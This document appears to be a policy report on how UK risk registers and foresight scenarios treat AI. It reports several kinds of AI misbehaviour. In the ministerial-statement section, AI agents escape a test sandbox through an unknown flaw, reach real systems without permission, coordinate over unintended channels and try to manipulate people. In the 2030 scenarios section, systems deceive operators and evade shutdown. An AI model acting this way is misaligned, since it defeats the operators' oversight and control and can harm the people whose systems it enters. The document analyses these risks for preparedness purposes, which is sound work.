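# National risk registers, threat assessments and official impact notices as channels for AI risk

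## How governments publish their assessments of national risks

A national risk register is a government's published list of the most serious risks to a country, such as pandemics, floods, power failures and terrorist attacks. Each entry describes a scenario and gives it separate scores for likelihood and harm. The United Kingdom published its first register in 2008. Its *National Risk Register 2023* was the first edition to match the government's classified assessment in structure, content and method. The newest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, appeared on 14 July 2026.

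Several kinds of official documents now mention artificial intelligence, and governments can write about its risks in two ways. They can issue an abstract warning, which states that AI is a risk without describing what would happen, to whom or how. Or they can publish a consequence document, which is any official text that describes an event's effects in detail, such as the number of dead, the services that would stop and the months before they came back. A detailed account of an AI disaster might change what citizens and legislators think and do about AI. It might also go unread, or frighten people without moving them to act. Governments have written consequence documents about other dangers for decades, and this record can be examined for evidence, though the documents differ considerably in purpose.

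### Five kinds of document

| Document | Author | Intended reader | Time horizon | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Central government, from the work of departments | Emergency planners, businesses, voluntary organisations | Two to five years | A scenario for each risk, with scores for likelihood and impact |
| Threat assessment | An intelligence, police or security agency | Ministers, officials, exposed industries | The present and near future | Judgements of what adversaries and other dangers may do, usually without impact scores |
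| Preparedness plan | The department responsible for the risk | Organisations that would have to respond | Several years, through to recovery | Roles, stockpiles and actions |
| Foresight scenario | Government futures analysts | Policymakers | Years to decades | One possible future, with no probability attached |
| Impact notice | A weather service or emergency authority | People in the path of the event | Hours to days | The damage to expect |

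Risk assessments deliberately cover different time horizons. In an older internal assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials explained that a risk calls for different actions at different stages. A risk that may occur within six months needs a contingency plan immediately, while one that develops more slowly leaves time to change policy.

A threat assessment and a register entry can give different information about the same danger. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, judged that ransomware "almost certainly represents the most likely disruptive threat" to the civil nuclear sector, according to The Record. This ranks ransomware above other kinds of attack but doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed or what would follow if it did. A register entry must include both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk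 Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 entry for a cyber attack on data centres gives a likelihood of 5–25% and an impact in the "moderate" band, which runs up to 200 deaths.

Foresight scenarios deliberately leave out probability. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025 as a companion to the register, includes an exercise in which organisations pick several long-term risks, write short stories about how they might combine, and trace the consequences up to twenty years ahead. It advises participants not to reject any idea as too improbable while brainstorming. The team that writes a register entry, by contrast, must discard highly unlikely extremes.

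Only the impact notice is written mainly for the public. Meteorologists call it an impact-based warning, and it is sent in much the same way as an emergency alert, such as the two that the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the UK government, sent to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly during the storms of January 2026. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) states that it is not aimed at the general public, and it directs households to a separate website with advice on preparing for emergencies. If a register entry shifts public opinion, it probably does so through journalists, legislators and employers.

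### How officials write a register entry

The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Officials consult experts inside and outside government about which risks to include. Each risk then gets an owner, normally the "lead government department", which handles the subject day to day, such as the health department for a pandemic or the energy department for a national power outage. After criticism from the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government made the Cabinet Office a joint leader for emergencies that would affect the whole system of government, but kept departments in charge of the detailed work.

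The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Planners use it as a standard to prepare against, not as a forecast. Much depends on where the owner draws the line between the plausible and the merely conceivable, and there is no formula for that. Outside experts advise on the scenario, and the owner can add variations for forms of the risk that would require different planning.

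Next the department estimates likelihood, the chance that this particular scenario occurs at least once in a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the period is shorter for malicious acts because these threats can change much more quickly. Officials estimate the natural and accidental risks from data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, they consider whether anyone intends to carry it out, whether they have the capability, and how vulnerable the target is. They turn the result into a percentage so that a flood and a bombing can go on the same chart.

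The department assesses impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour (including public outrage) and international relations (including damage to the country's standing abroad). Officials score each dimension from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, then combine the seven scores into an overall score from 1 to 5. The 2025 edition gives no formula for combining them, but according to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the overall score. The likelihood bands and the 2025 edition's example thresholds for deaths and cost are as follows.

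| Score | Likelihood | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Both scales are logarithmic. Each step up in likelihood is about a fivefold increase in probability, and each threshold for deaths is five times the one before. This lets officials plot a rail accident and a nuclear accident on the same matrix. But anything that kills more than 1,000 people scores 5, whether it kills 1,001 or a million, so the matrix does not distinguish a very bad disaster from one that would set back a whole civilisation.

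Because the two assessment periods differ in length, two risks in the same likelihood column can also differ by more than a factor of two in their yearly chance of happening. If the chance of an event is the same every year, a natural hazard in the 5–25% band has a yearly chance of roughly 1% to 5.6%, while an attack in the same band has a yearly chance of roughly 2.5% to 13.4%.

The verbal labels for likelihood cause more confusion than the numbers. In the 2026 guide, officials call a 5–25% likelihood "high", but the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use labels the same range "highly unlikely". Each label makes sense in its own scheme, since every event in the register is fairly rare and 5–25% is high compared with the rest. But readers see only one of the two labels. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the attack on data centres was "highly unlikely", while the Business Continuity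 Institute's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) said that a pandemic, which is in the same 5–25% band, had a high likelihood.

Panels of experts then challenge the draft, looking for weak evidence and for scores that are out of line with those of other risks. Each panel has an independent chair and members from government, industry, charities, universities and local emergency services, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Officials also give each score a confidence rating, and on the chart for an individual risk they show the uncertainty as lines extending from the plotted point. Finally, they place the risk on a five-by-five matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. The 2026 register contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, but not all of them have their own place on the matrix.

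The UK government publishes most of its risk assessment, but it omits some highly sensitive risks for reasons of national security or commercial confidentiality. It describes others without scoring them. The 2025 edition, for example, includes a written summary of a conventional attack on the UK mainland but does not place it on the matrix. Officials also group related sensitive risks, such as attacks on different kinds of infrastructure, and plot only the group's average score. This average can mislead because the scale is logarithmic. A group containing one "moderate" attack and one "catastrophic" attack would appear as "significant", with no sign that it included a catastrophic one.

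For risks that are not sensitive, the internal and public versions can be very similar. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry released a page on pandemics from the internal assessment, marked "official sensitive". Its description of the scenario matches the Cabinet Office's published version almost word for word. The internal page also names the health department as the owner of the risk.

### The pandemic entry

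Entry 56 in the 2026 register is a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, which the World Health Organization calls "Disease X". The UK government puts its likelihood at 5–25% over five years and rates its impact as catastrophic, assuming up to half the population develops symptoms.

The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, the web version of the 2023 entry, gives the fullest public account of the scenario. In it, half of a population of about 67 million (33.5 million people) fall ill. About 4% of them (1.34 million) need hospital care, and 2.5% (up to 840,000) die. The emergency phase lasts at least nine months, in one wave or several, and recovery in health and social care may take years. The *Pandemic preparedness strategy* from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) still gives these totals, taken from the 2025 register.

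All of this describes an unmitigated pandemic. Officials assume that no government measure slows transmission and that people do not change their behaviour. The scenario is deliberately unrealistic as a prediction, because it shows how large a problem the measures would have to deal with. The deaths alone are 840 times the threshold for the top impact score. On the 2026 matrix, the pandemic is in the top row, one column from the right, and shares its box only with the failure of the water supply. The box to its right, for catastrophes with a likelihood above 25%, is empty. Terrorist attacks in public places are in the right-hand column, but one row down, at "significant".

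The health service can use the figure of 1.34 million people needing hospital care to estimate beds and staff, and local authorities can use the number of deaths to plan for mortuaries. The Cabinet Office entry also lists the capabilities that a response would require, including early detection, contact tracing and testing that can expand quickly, stockpiles of protective equipment, and plans for excess deaths. NHS England's *Risk management* describes the register as the guide for its emergency planning assessments. In England, 38 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health bodies, write registers for their own areas, and all rank pandemic preparedness as a high priority. The government advises businesses to check that they could cope with long staff absences and broken supply chains.

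Much of this preparation is useful whatever the cause. Officials choose the risks in the NSRA to represent the range of things that could go wrong, then plan for the consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties or loss of power. These plans can still help when a scenario is wrong about the cause. Before 2023, for example, the published pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, and Covid-19 was a different disease.

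An entry in the national register does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. Severe space weather (solar storms that can disrupt power grids and satellites) has long had a scenario and scores. Yet the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that central government had an incomplete understanding of how different sectors planned to respond, and that exercises to test the plans had been limited. In March 2026, the board of NHS England noticed that the organisation's strategic risk list included cyber risk but not pandemics, although both are in the national register.

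### Acute and chronic risks

Pandemics get a scenario and scores because the government classes them as acute. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or an attack. A chronic risk is a continuing problem that erodes security, the economy or a way of life over years. Examples include climate change and antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them. The government removed chronic risks from the NSRA in 2022 and from the register in 2023.

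Chronic risks such as climate change fit poorly in the register, partly because of how it measures likelihood. A likelihood score is the chance that something happens at least once in two or five years. That works for a dam collapse, but climate change is already happening, so its score would be 100%. Planners want to know how fast it will progress and what it will affect, which the score doesn't show. The UK government similarly describes probabilistic assessment as less effective for systemic and enduring risks. The other reason is that the register's readers are people who respond to emergencies, while chronic risks mostly call for changes in policy.

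Chronic risks can be as large as acute ones. The UK government estimated in 2023 that antimicrobial resistance causes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK. If officials scored one year of antimicrobial resistance as a single event, the deaths alone would put it far into the catastrophic band.

The government also decides where the boundary between acute and chronic risks lies. The 2020 register had an entry for serious and organised crime, which the government removed when it redefined that risk as chronic. The register can still cover the effects of a chronic risk. Climate change has no entry, but floods and heatwaves, which it makes more likely, do. The government now requires the owners of acute risks to show, at every update, how chronic risks contribute to those risks.

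The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science use a different method for the 26 chronic risks, which include AI. They review the literature, run workshops on possible futures and map how the risks affect one another. The assessments cover the current evidence, possible developments and examples of mitigation. They have no reasonable worst-case scenario, likelihood band or place on the matrix, so emergency planners have no figures for deaths or duration on which to base plans.

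## AI in the UK National Risk Register

The government has listed AI as a chronic risk since 2023 and has written more about it over time, but has not given it a scored scenario of its own.

### The 2023 register and the Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) included AI among the chronic risks, which took up about three pages of the chapter on method, before the scored entries. In the foreword, the government wrote that technologies such as AI would bring opportunities "but also a number of risks", which that sentence did not specify. The 2025 edition also mentioned AI as a chronic risk.

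The UK government gave a longer account in July 2025, in a four-page entry on AI in its Chronic Risks Analysis. The entry is mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Many of the harms it describes were already occurring or seemed close. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, which may harm vulnerable groups most. Attackers can distort a model's outputs by inserting bad data into its training set. Criminals can use AI to commit fraud and produce child sexual abuse material. If companies automate office work, employment and income tax receipts may fall.

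The entry also briefly covers the future. In the near term, officials expect that AI-generated disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, and that models anyone can download could help less skilled attackers. Further ahead, they are unsure how many jobs AI will displace, and they think an arms race between countries could make it harder to agree on rules against misuse.

The gravest consequence appears only in a diagram at the end, which links AI to seven other risks. The link to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks has the note "Frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons". The diagram does not show who might do this, how much AI would help or how many people could die.

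The entry's headline figure is that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which measures the technology's growth rather than its harm. For another chronic risk, antimicrobial resistance, the government has put a number on yearly deaths. Those deaths are already happening and doctors can count them, while most of the AI harms in the entry are hard to count or still to come.

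The entry also leaves out loss of control, where an AI system acts outside anyone's control and stopping it is difficult or impossible. The closest remark, in the definition, is that advances in AI could outpace safety measures. In every serious attack the entry describes, the attacker is human.

The same document includes a short AI scenario as an example for organisations running their own workshops. In the scenario, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and more severe. Companies try to hire more security staff, but there are too few skilled workers, so many companies stay exposed. This is more useful to a planner than a list of harms, because each step leads to the next and a company can ask at which step it would be in trouble. But it doesn't give the scale of the damage, so a reader can't tell whether a dozen companies fail or half the economy stops.

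The analysis has quickly become dated. In 2025, officials gave generating content, passing exams and making images from text prompts as examples of what AI could do. A year later, ministers told Parliament about AI systems that had broken out of test environments. The government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans a new analysis before this Parliament ends, which could be as late as 2029.

### AI in the 2026 edition

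The UK government discusses AI twice in its guide to the 2026 register. It gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change. In a paragraph on recent developments, it says it monitors how AI affects the risks in the register. Its example is cyber attacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and more efficient and allowing less skilled people to carry them out. The government doesn't include AI among the most significant risks in the guide or the six it describes in detail.

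The government therefore treats AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse. This has a practical advantage, because a single AI entry could not cover so many different industries. The official responsible for the risk of a cyber attack on the water supply, for example, knows the water industry and now has to show at each update how AI changes that risk. The disadvantage is that the scores don't show AI's contribution separately, and the guide gives no figure for how much AI has raised the likelihood or impact of any risk.

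The Cabinet Office took the same approach when it announced the new edition in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). Officials added seven risks, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and linked these attacks to the rapid spread of increasingly sophisticated AI. Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, said AI gave criminals new ways to attack. He was describing people who use AI as a tool, which is a different problem from an AI system acting against the wishes of the people running it.

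The new entry for a cyber attack on data infrastructure includes details that the AI entry lacks. Its scenario is a sophisticated attack on one or more colocation data centres, where several companies rent space for their servers. The figures below come from Infosecurity Magazine's report on the register.

| Field | Cyber attack on data infrastructure (2026 register) | AI (Chronic Risks Analysis) |
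|---|---|---|
| Event | An attack on one or more data centres, with theft of data | No single event |
| Likelihood | 5–25% | None |
| Deaths | Up to 200 | None |
| Casualties | Up to 400 | None |
| Cost | Hundreds of millions of pounds | None |
| Recovery | Days to weeks for the initial recovery, possibly years to restore information | None |

A company that rents space in such a building can ask whether it could operate for two weeks without its servers, but no company could draw a similar question from the AI entry.

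However, the figures in the scored entry are less exact than they look. The deaths and the cost both match the limits of the "moderate" band, so "up to 200" deaths may mean only that officials chose the third of five bands. To score an AI scenario, officials would also only need to decide which of the five very wide bands was most plausible, rather than predict a number of deaths.

### The science department's AI risk register

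In February 2026, Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, asked the government whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say whether it would. He replied that the government kept all the risks under review and that AI was already in the 2025 register as a chronic risk (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which covered risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and included loss-of-control scenarios.

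By early 2026, then, officials had written at least some scenarios of the kind that Mohamed wanted. It is unclear whether the department published any of them. Jarvis did not quote from the AI register or say whether it had likelihood or impact scores. The scenarios might be as detailed as the one for a pandemic, or they might be a line each.

Two other written questions from the same day went to the science department. One asked how the department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the department, replied on 5 March without giving a definition (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He wrote that many experts took the possibility of loss of control seriously, and mentioned research by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems, and up to £27 million for outside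 projects on making AI behave as intended. The other question asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control across departments. Narayan gave the same reply, word for word, which named no mechanism for coordination.

These replies matter because preparing for an emergency requires both a definition and someone in charge. If two departments mean different things by loss of control, they can't tell whether their scenarios overlap, and neither knows when to start its plan. But an unhelpful parliamentary answer is weak evidence about what officials do in private, because the government may have had a working definition and chosen not to publish it.

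Andy Burnham's new administration then disbanded the science department, and by 22 July peers were asking about its plans for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). In their statements on AI that autumn, ministers did not say what had happened to the AI risk register. But responsibility for AI did move closer to the people who run the National Risk Register. Narayan, who had replied from the science department in March, issued the autumn's main statements to Parliament from the Cabinet Office.

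### Ministers' reasons for acting, July to December 2026

On 14 July, the day the new register came out, the government named AI as a driver of cyber attacks in an announcement, and the House of Lords debated the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would require providers of essential services, such as health, energy and transport, to identify and manage cyber threats. A minister told the House that the UK was now the most targeted country in Europe for cyber attacks, according to the record on Westminster Brief. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reported that critics complained that day of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill.

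Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all reported incidents involving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little human involvement. Narayan (2026) described the incidents to Parliament on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update*. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Some got into real systems they were not supposed to reach. In one case, hundreds of agents set up unintended communication channels and used them to coordinate for several days. Some agents also tried to get real people to do things the operators had not intended.

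Narayan said that all of these incidents began in testing or development, and that in some cases testers had deliberately weakened the safeguards. The AI Security Institute had intentionally given its agents internet access. Other environments were misconfigured, and some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to operate on that assumption after they reached the real internet. Narayan said that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

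In the same statement, Narayan said that the organisations affected had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. The two claims are compatible if those standards require less than the best existing practice, or if prevention depends mostly on whoever runs the agents. In either case, an organisation could meet the standards and still have someone else's AI agent in its systems.

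The September statement was much more concrete than the AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis, because it described particular events, how they happened and what might have stopped them. But it covered only near misses, with no deaths, costs or lost services, so it gave Parliament reason to worry but no estimate of how much harm a more serious incident could do.

Narayan cited these incidents as the reason for the statement and listed what the government was doing. The largest item specific to AI was £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a government team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents. The money came from the Defence Investment Plan, and Narayan did not say when ministers had agreed to spend it. They may have decided on the programmes before the summer's incidents, then used the incidents to explain the decision.

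Peers wanted the government to go further and called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, including an "AI kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). According to the article, the other half of the problem was British companies' dependence on foreign technology.

On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that officials were starting to plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Officials would need to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. Ministers would also consider using the cyber bill's rules to cover loss of control, for example by having organisations report near misses. This went well beyond the March replies, in which Narayan named no mechanism for coordinating preparations.

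The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), also gave a rough definition of loss of control, describing it as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This is a low threshold, since an agent that slips past its monitors for an hour and is then switched off has evaded oversight, even though its operators regained control easily. Some of the summer's incidents would probably count as loss of control under this definition, but probably not under a stricter one that requires control to be hard or impossible to regain. The choice of definition would greatly affect any likelihood score, since something that has already happened several times in testing can't be very unlikely.

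In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) gave another reason for acting. Narayan said the public had recently heard "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees, and was right to expect the government to take such warnings seriously. Narayan did not support these warnings with an official assessment of what would happen if they proved right.

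A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill, which critics had said in July ignored AI. The amendment was meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described what was probably the same change as a clause giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. By October, one critic thought the bill gave the government too much power over AI companies.

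On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham warned that AI could soon operate without human control and called for urgent international agreement. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that the reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and humans drop out of the process. The warning was about the future, and the summer's incidents were at most early signs of what Burnham described.

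Narayan's two written statements cite incidents, growing capabilities and gaps in existing protections as reasons to act. Neither mentions the National Risk Register or the Chronic Risks Analysis. In July, Jones cited the spread of AI as a reason to update the register, not the register as a reason to act on AI. The register may still have had some influence, because ministers see the classified assessment and needn't cite it. But when they justified new spending and new powers to Parliament, they described what AI agents had done.

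### Arguments for an acute AI entry

Listing AI as an acute risk would mean naming a body responsible for it. In its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government explained that in a national power outage, the energy department would work with the electricity system operator to restore power, other departments would deal with the effects on hospitals or schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate. Responsibility for an AI emergency is less clear. The October plans involve the Cabinet Office, the National Cyber Security Centre, the digital and culture department and the AI Security Institute, while a separate taskforce reports to the Prime Minister. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital networks, all of these bodies would have a reason to get involved, and it isn't obvious which one would make decisions in the first hour.

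An entry would also show outsiders the government's thinking. Expert panels would challenge the scenario, businesses and local resilience forums could plan for it, and exercises could follow. In 2027, ministers and hundreds of officials are likely to rehearse their response to hybrid attacks on the UK, which combine methods such as sabotage and cyber attacks. The Cabinet Office is keeping the precise scenario secret, so it may involve AI. A public AI entry would give planners in all sectors a common starting point for their own exercises.

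Scored risks can attract a lot of money. The government has committed around £1 billion to health protection under its new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion to a network of biosecurity centres, compared with £115 million for the two AI programmes. Britain had recently lived through a pandemic, which explains the difference better than the register's scores do.

Events in 2026 weaken this case somewhat. The government began planning for AI agent incidents without a scored entry, while exercises for severe space weather remain limited even though it has had an entry for years. An entry therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for preparation. It would be more useful for making officials finish the work, because they have to fill in the details of a scenario and can check them at each update, whereas a ministerial promise to develop plans has no such schedule.

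### Arguments against an acute AI entry

One objection to publishing a likelihood for loss of control over AI is that there is no base rate, meaning a record of how often it happens. Engineers can estimate the likelihood of floods from decades of river levels, but no AI system has caused a national emergency by escaping control. Any percentage would be a guess, and publishing it in the same format as the flood risk could make it look more reliable than it is.

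The UK government already scores unprecedented events. The 2026 register places a nuclear miscalculation between countries other than the UK and its allies in the 1–5% likelihood band, although no such miscalculation has ever led to a nuclear strike. Officials can also show how unsure they are. For a widespread digital outage, the published range runs from 1% to more than 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An AI entry could have a range at least as wide.

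Officials might also adapt their method for assessing attacks, which considers intent, capability and vulnerability. The AI Security Institute studies whether models can evade human control and how prone they are to act against their instructions, as Narayan described in March. These two measures correspond fairly closely to capability and intent. Vulnerability would depend on how well companies contain and monitor their agents. Like the method for terrorist attacks, this approach would not produce a reliable probability.

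The register looks only two or five years ahead, so a danger that most experts expect later would get a low likelihood score now, but that wouldn't keep it out. The government includes a national power outage as a risk of low likelihood and catastrophic impact. Choosing between the two periods is harder. If no human intends a loss of control, the rules point to five years, but AI changes even faster than the human threats for which officials use the shorter period. Narayan told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks that AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that pace, that length would grow about 28-fold in two years and about 4,000-fold in five. An estimate for the full five years would have to cover systems very different from any that the institute has tested.

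Many people who want AI in the register worry about human extinction, or at least about an AI system that permanently takes power from governments. Under the rule against extremes, officials could well decide that these outcomes are too unlikely for a reasonable worst-case scenario. They would then write a less severe scenario, such as AI agents disrupting payments and hospitals for several weeks. Readers might conclude that this was the worst the government thought AI could do.

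The strongest objection is that the government already plans for consequences common to many disasters. If an AI agent cut off the electricity, people would need the same generators, water tankers and emergency shelters as after a storm. This is largely right for the physical effects, and a separate AI stockpile would make little sense.

The argument that existing plans for common consequences are enough is less convincing for the first stage of the response. Engineers can repair the lines after a storm passes, but an AI agent that is still running could copy itself to other machines or break systems again after engineers restore them, so someone has to find and stop it before recovery can begin. The Cabinet Office wrote in October that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding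 would require new expertise. If officials believe this, they can't also hold that the existing plans are enough.

The government may have a scored scenario even though there is no public entry. It leaves some sensitive risks out of the register, and it can publish a heading while withholding the analysis, as it did with end-to-end encryption in the list of chronic risks. A detailed account of how an AI system might escape control could help someone trying to cause this. But the government publishes scenarios for attacks on data centres and water systems without giving attackers instructions, and it could describe an AI incident at the same level of detail.

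### What an AI scenario would have to contain

Officials writing an entry for loss of control would have to fill in the same fields as for any other acute risk. Several of those fields raise questions that don't come up for floods or power failures.

| Field | What officials would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Owner | Which department leads, and who makes decisions in the first hours |
| Event | What kind of AI system is involved, who was running it, how it escaped control and what it does next |
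| Upper limit | Which outcomes are plausible and which are extremes to leave out |
| Likelihood | Whether to use two years or five, and how wide a range to give |
| Human welfare | How people would die or be injured, and in which impact band the total falls |
| Essential services | Which services fail, for how many people and for how long |
| Economy | The cost of the damage, and of switching off AI systems that businesses rely on |
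| Environment | Whether the disruption would cause pollution, for example from industrial sites |
| Security | Whether police, military or intelligence systems are affected |
| Public behaviour | Whether people panic, protest or stop trusting digital services |
| International relations | What happens if the system is running in another country, or if other countries blame the UK |
| Response | Who can shut the system down, under which law and with whose technical help |
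| Recovery | How anyone would confirm that no copies are still running |

Some of these questions have partial answers. The summer's incidents suggest how an agent might escape, and existing entries for power, water and data centres suggest what it might damage. Experts have also tried scoring loss of control on similar scales. The response field is probably the least settled. Ministers can order a British power company to act, but the most capable AI models come mostly from American and Chinese companies. Some models are free for anyone to download, so no single company could switch off every copy. In the October speech, Narayan acknowledged that openly distributed models mean Britain cannot isolate itself.

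The upper limit on the scenario's severity would affect the rest of the entry. In a mild scenario, a company's AI agents might damage its customers' systems for a few days before engineers stop them. The entry would then look much like the one for a digital outage, and officials might reasonably ask why they needed both. In a severe scenario, engineers might be unable to stop the agents for months. That would require plans that no existing entry provides, but expert panels would want to know why the scenario was plausible. Officials would have to support either scenario with evidence from tests and incidents, and the tested systems might be obsolete before the next edition of the register.

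## The UK government's scenarios for AI in 2030

On 15 June 2026, a month before the new register came out, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on science and long-term change, published five AI scenarios separately from the register, in *AI Scenarios 2030*. They are foresight scenarios, so they have no probabilities attached. In one, "Take-Off", an AI system deceives its operators while it controls critical systems. The government's entry on AI as a chronic risk contains nothing like this, and the scenarios are the most concrete official British account of what AI might do to the country.

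In 2023, officials quickly wrote an earlier set of scenarios, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. The report is dated January 2024, but the government published it only in April 2025. Each scenario included turning points for 2025, such as a shortage of advanced chips or a collapse in AI investment, so the public first read about these events in the year they were supposed to happen.

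The AI Security Institute and the science department helped with the 2026 rewrite of the scenarios. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wants departments to use them as a shared starting point for long-term planning. But the report is marked "This is not a statement of policy", so departments can ignore it without breaking any commitment.

### How officials chose the scenarios

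In 2023, officials listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five: how capable it becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each of the five, they defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

GO-Science then compared each pair of outcomes and removed the combinations that made least sense. Experts thought, for example, that very capable AI fitted better with a few companies controlling access, because building it would probably take huge amounts of computing power and data. This left 13 combinations, and experts voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting. The test for coherence was fairly loose, since one of the five still paired the highest capability with completely open access.

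Experts chose the scenarios for variety, so the number of scenarios in which something happens doesn't show how likely it is. For example, an AI system hides its goals from its operators in one of the five 2026 scenarios, but this doesn't mean that officials put the chance of this happening at 20%.

For the new edition, officials separated job losses from the wider question of how much people use AI, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. They scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. Four of the five scenarios are rewritten versions of old ones. GO-Science added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. In 2023, officials had deliberately left out any largely favourable future.

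| Scenario | Capability | Wide access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A security score of 5 means that AI systems generally do what their operators intend, and a score of 1 means that they often evade control. The scores show only where a scenario falls within the range that officials consider plausible for 2030. They resemble the register's impact scores but don't correspond to any number of deaths or pounds. They are also rough, as officials give Slow Burn a 3 for access in the main text and a 2 in an annex.

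### Three speeds of progress

The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In the slowest, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In the middle one, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the fastest, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

By one measure, the middle trajectory looks cautious, because it does not need progress to continue at its recent pace. GO-Science cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2024, the best models could complete software tasks about four minutes long roughly half the time. By February 2026, the length had risen to 12 hours. On the middle trajectory, AI in 2030 completes tasks that would take an experienced person a month or more. If the length of tasks doubled every seven months, which is the slower trend in the report's evidence, models would reach a working month of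 about 160 hours in spring 2028. At the pace of the previous two years, they would reach it in early 2027. The comparison is loose, because METR's figures cover software tasks and a 50% success rate, while the scenarios assume that errors are rare in many kinds of work.

The two scenarios on the slowest trajectory differ mainly in who has access to AI. In Slow Burn, companies give AI systems little freedom, and the effects on growth and jobs are small. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best ones. Attackers generally outpace defenders, and companies in exposed sectors lay off many junior staff.

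On the middle trajectory, the scenarios differ in whether AI helps workers or replaces them. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most tasks, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, companies automate most work that someone could do remotely. Unemployment rises to recession levels, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit goes abroad.

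Open Frontier also includes loss of control, although its AI is among the least capable in the set. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems through sabotage, misalignment (when a system pursues goals its operators did not intend) or failures that spread from one agent to another. The rogue systems coordinate large numbers of copies, gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. Emergency planners may find this scenario more useful than Take-Off, because they can plan for an outage and don't have to believe in superhuman AI to take it seriously. But the passage is only a few sentences long and doesn't specify which services fail or for how long.

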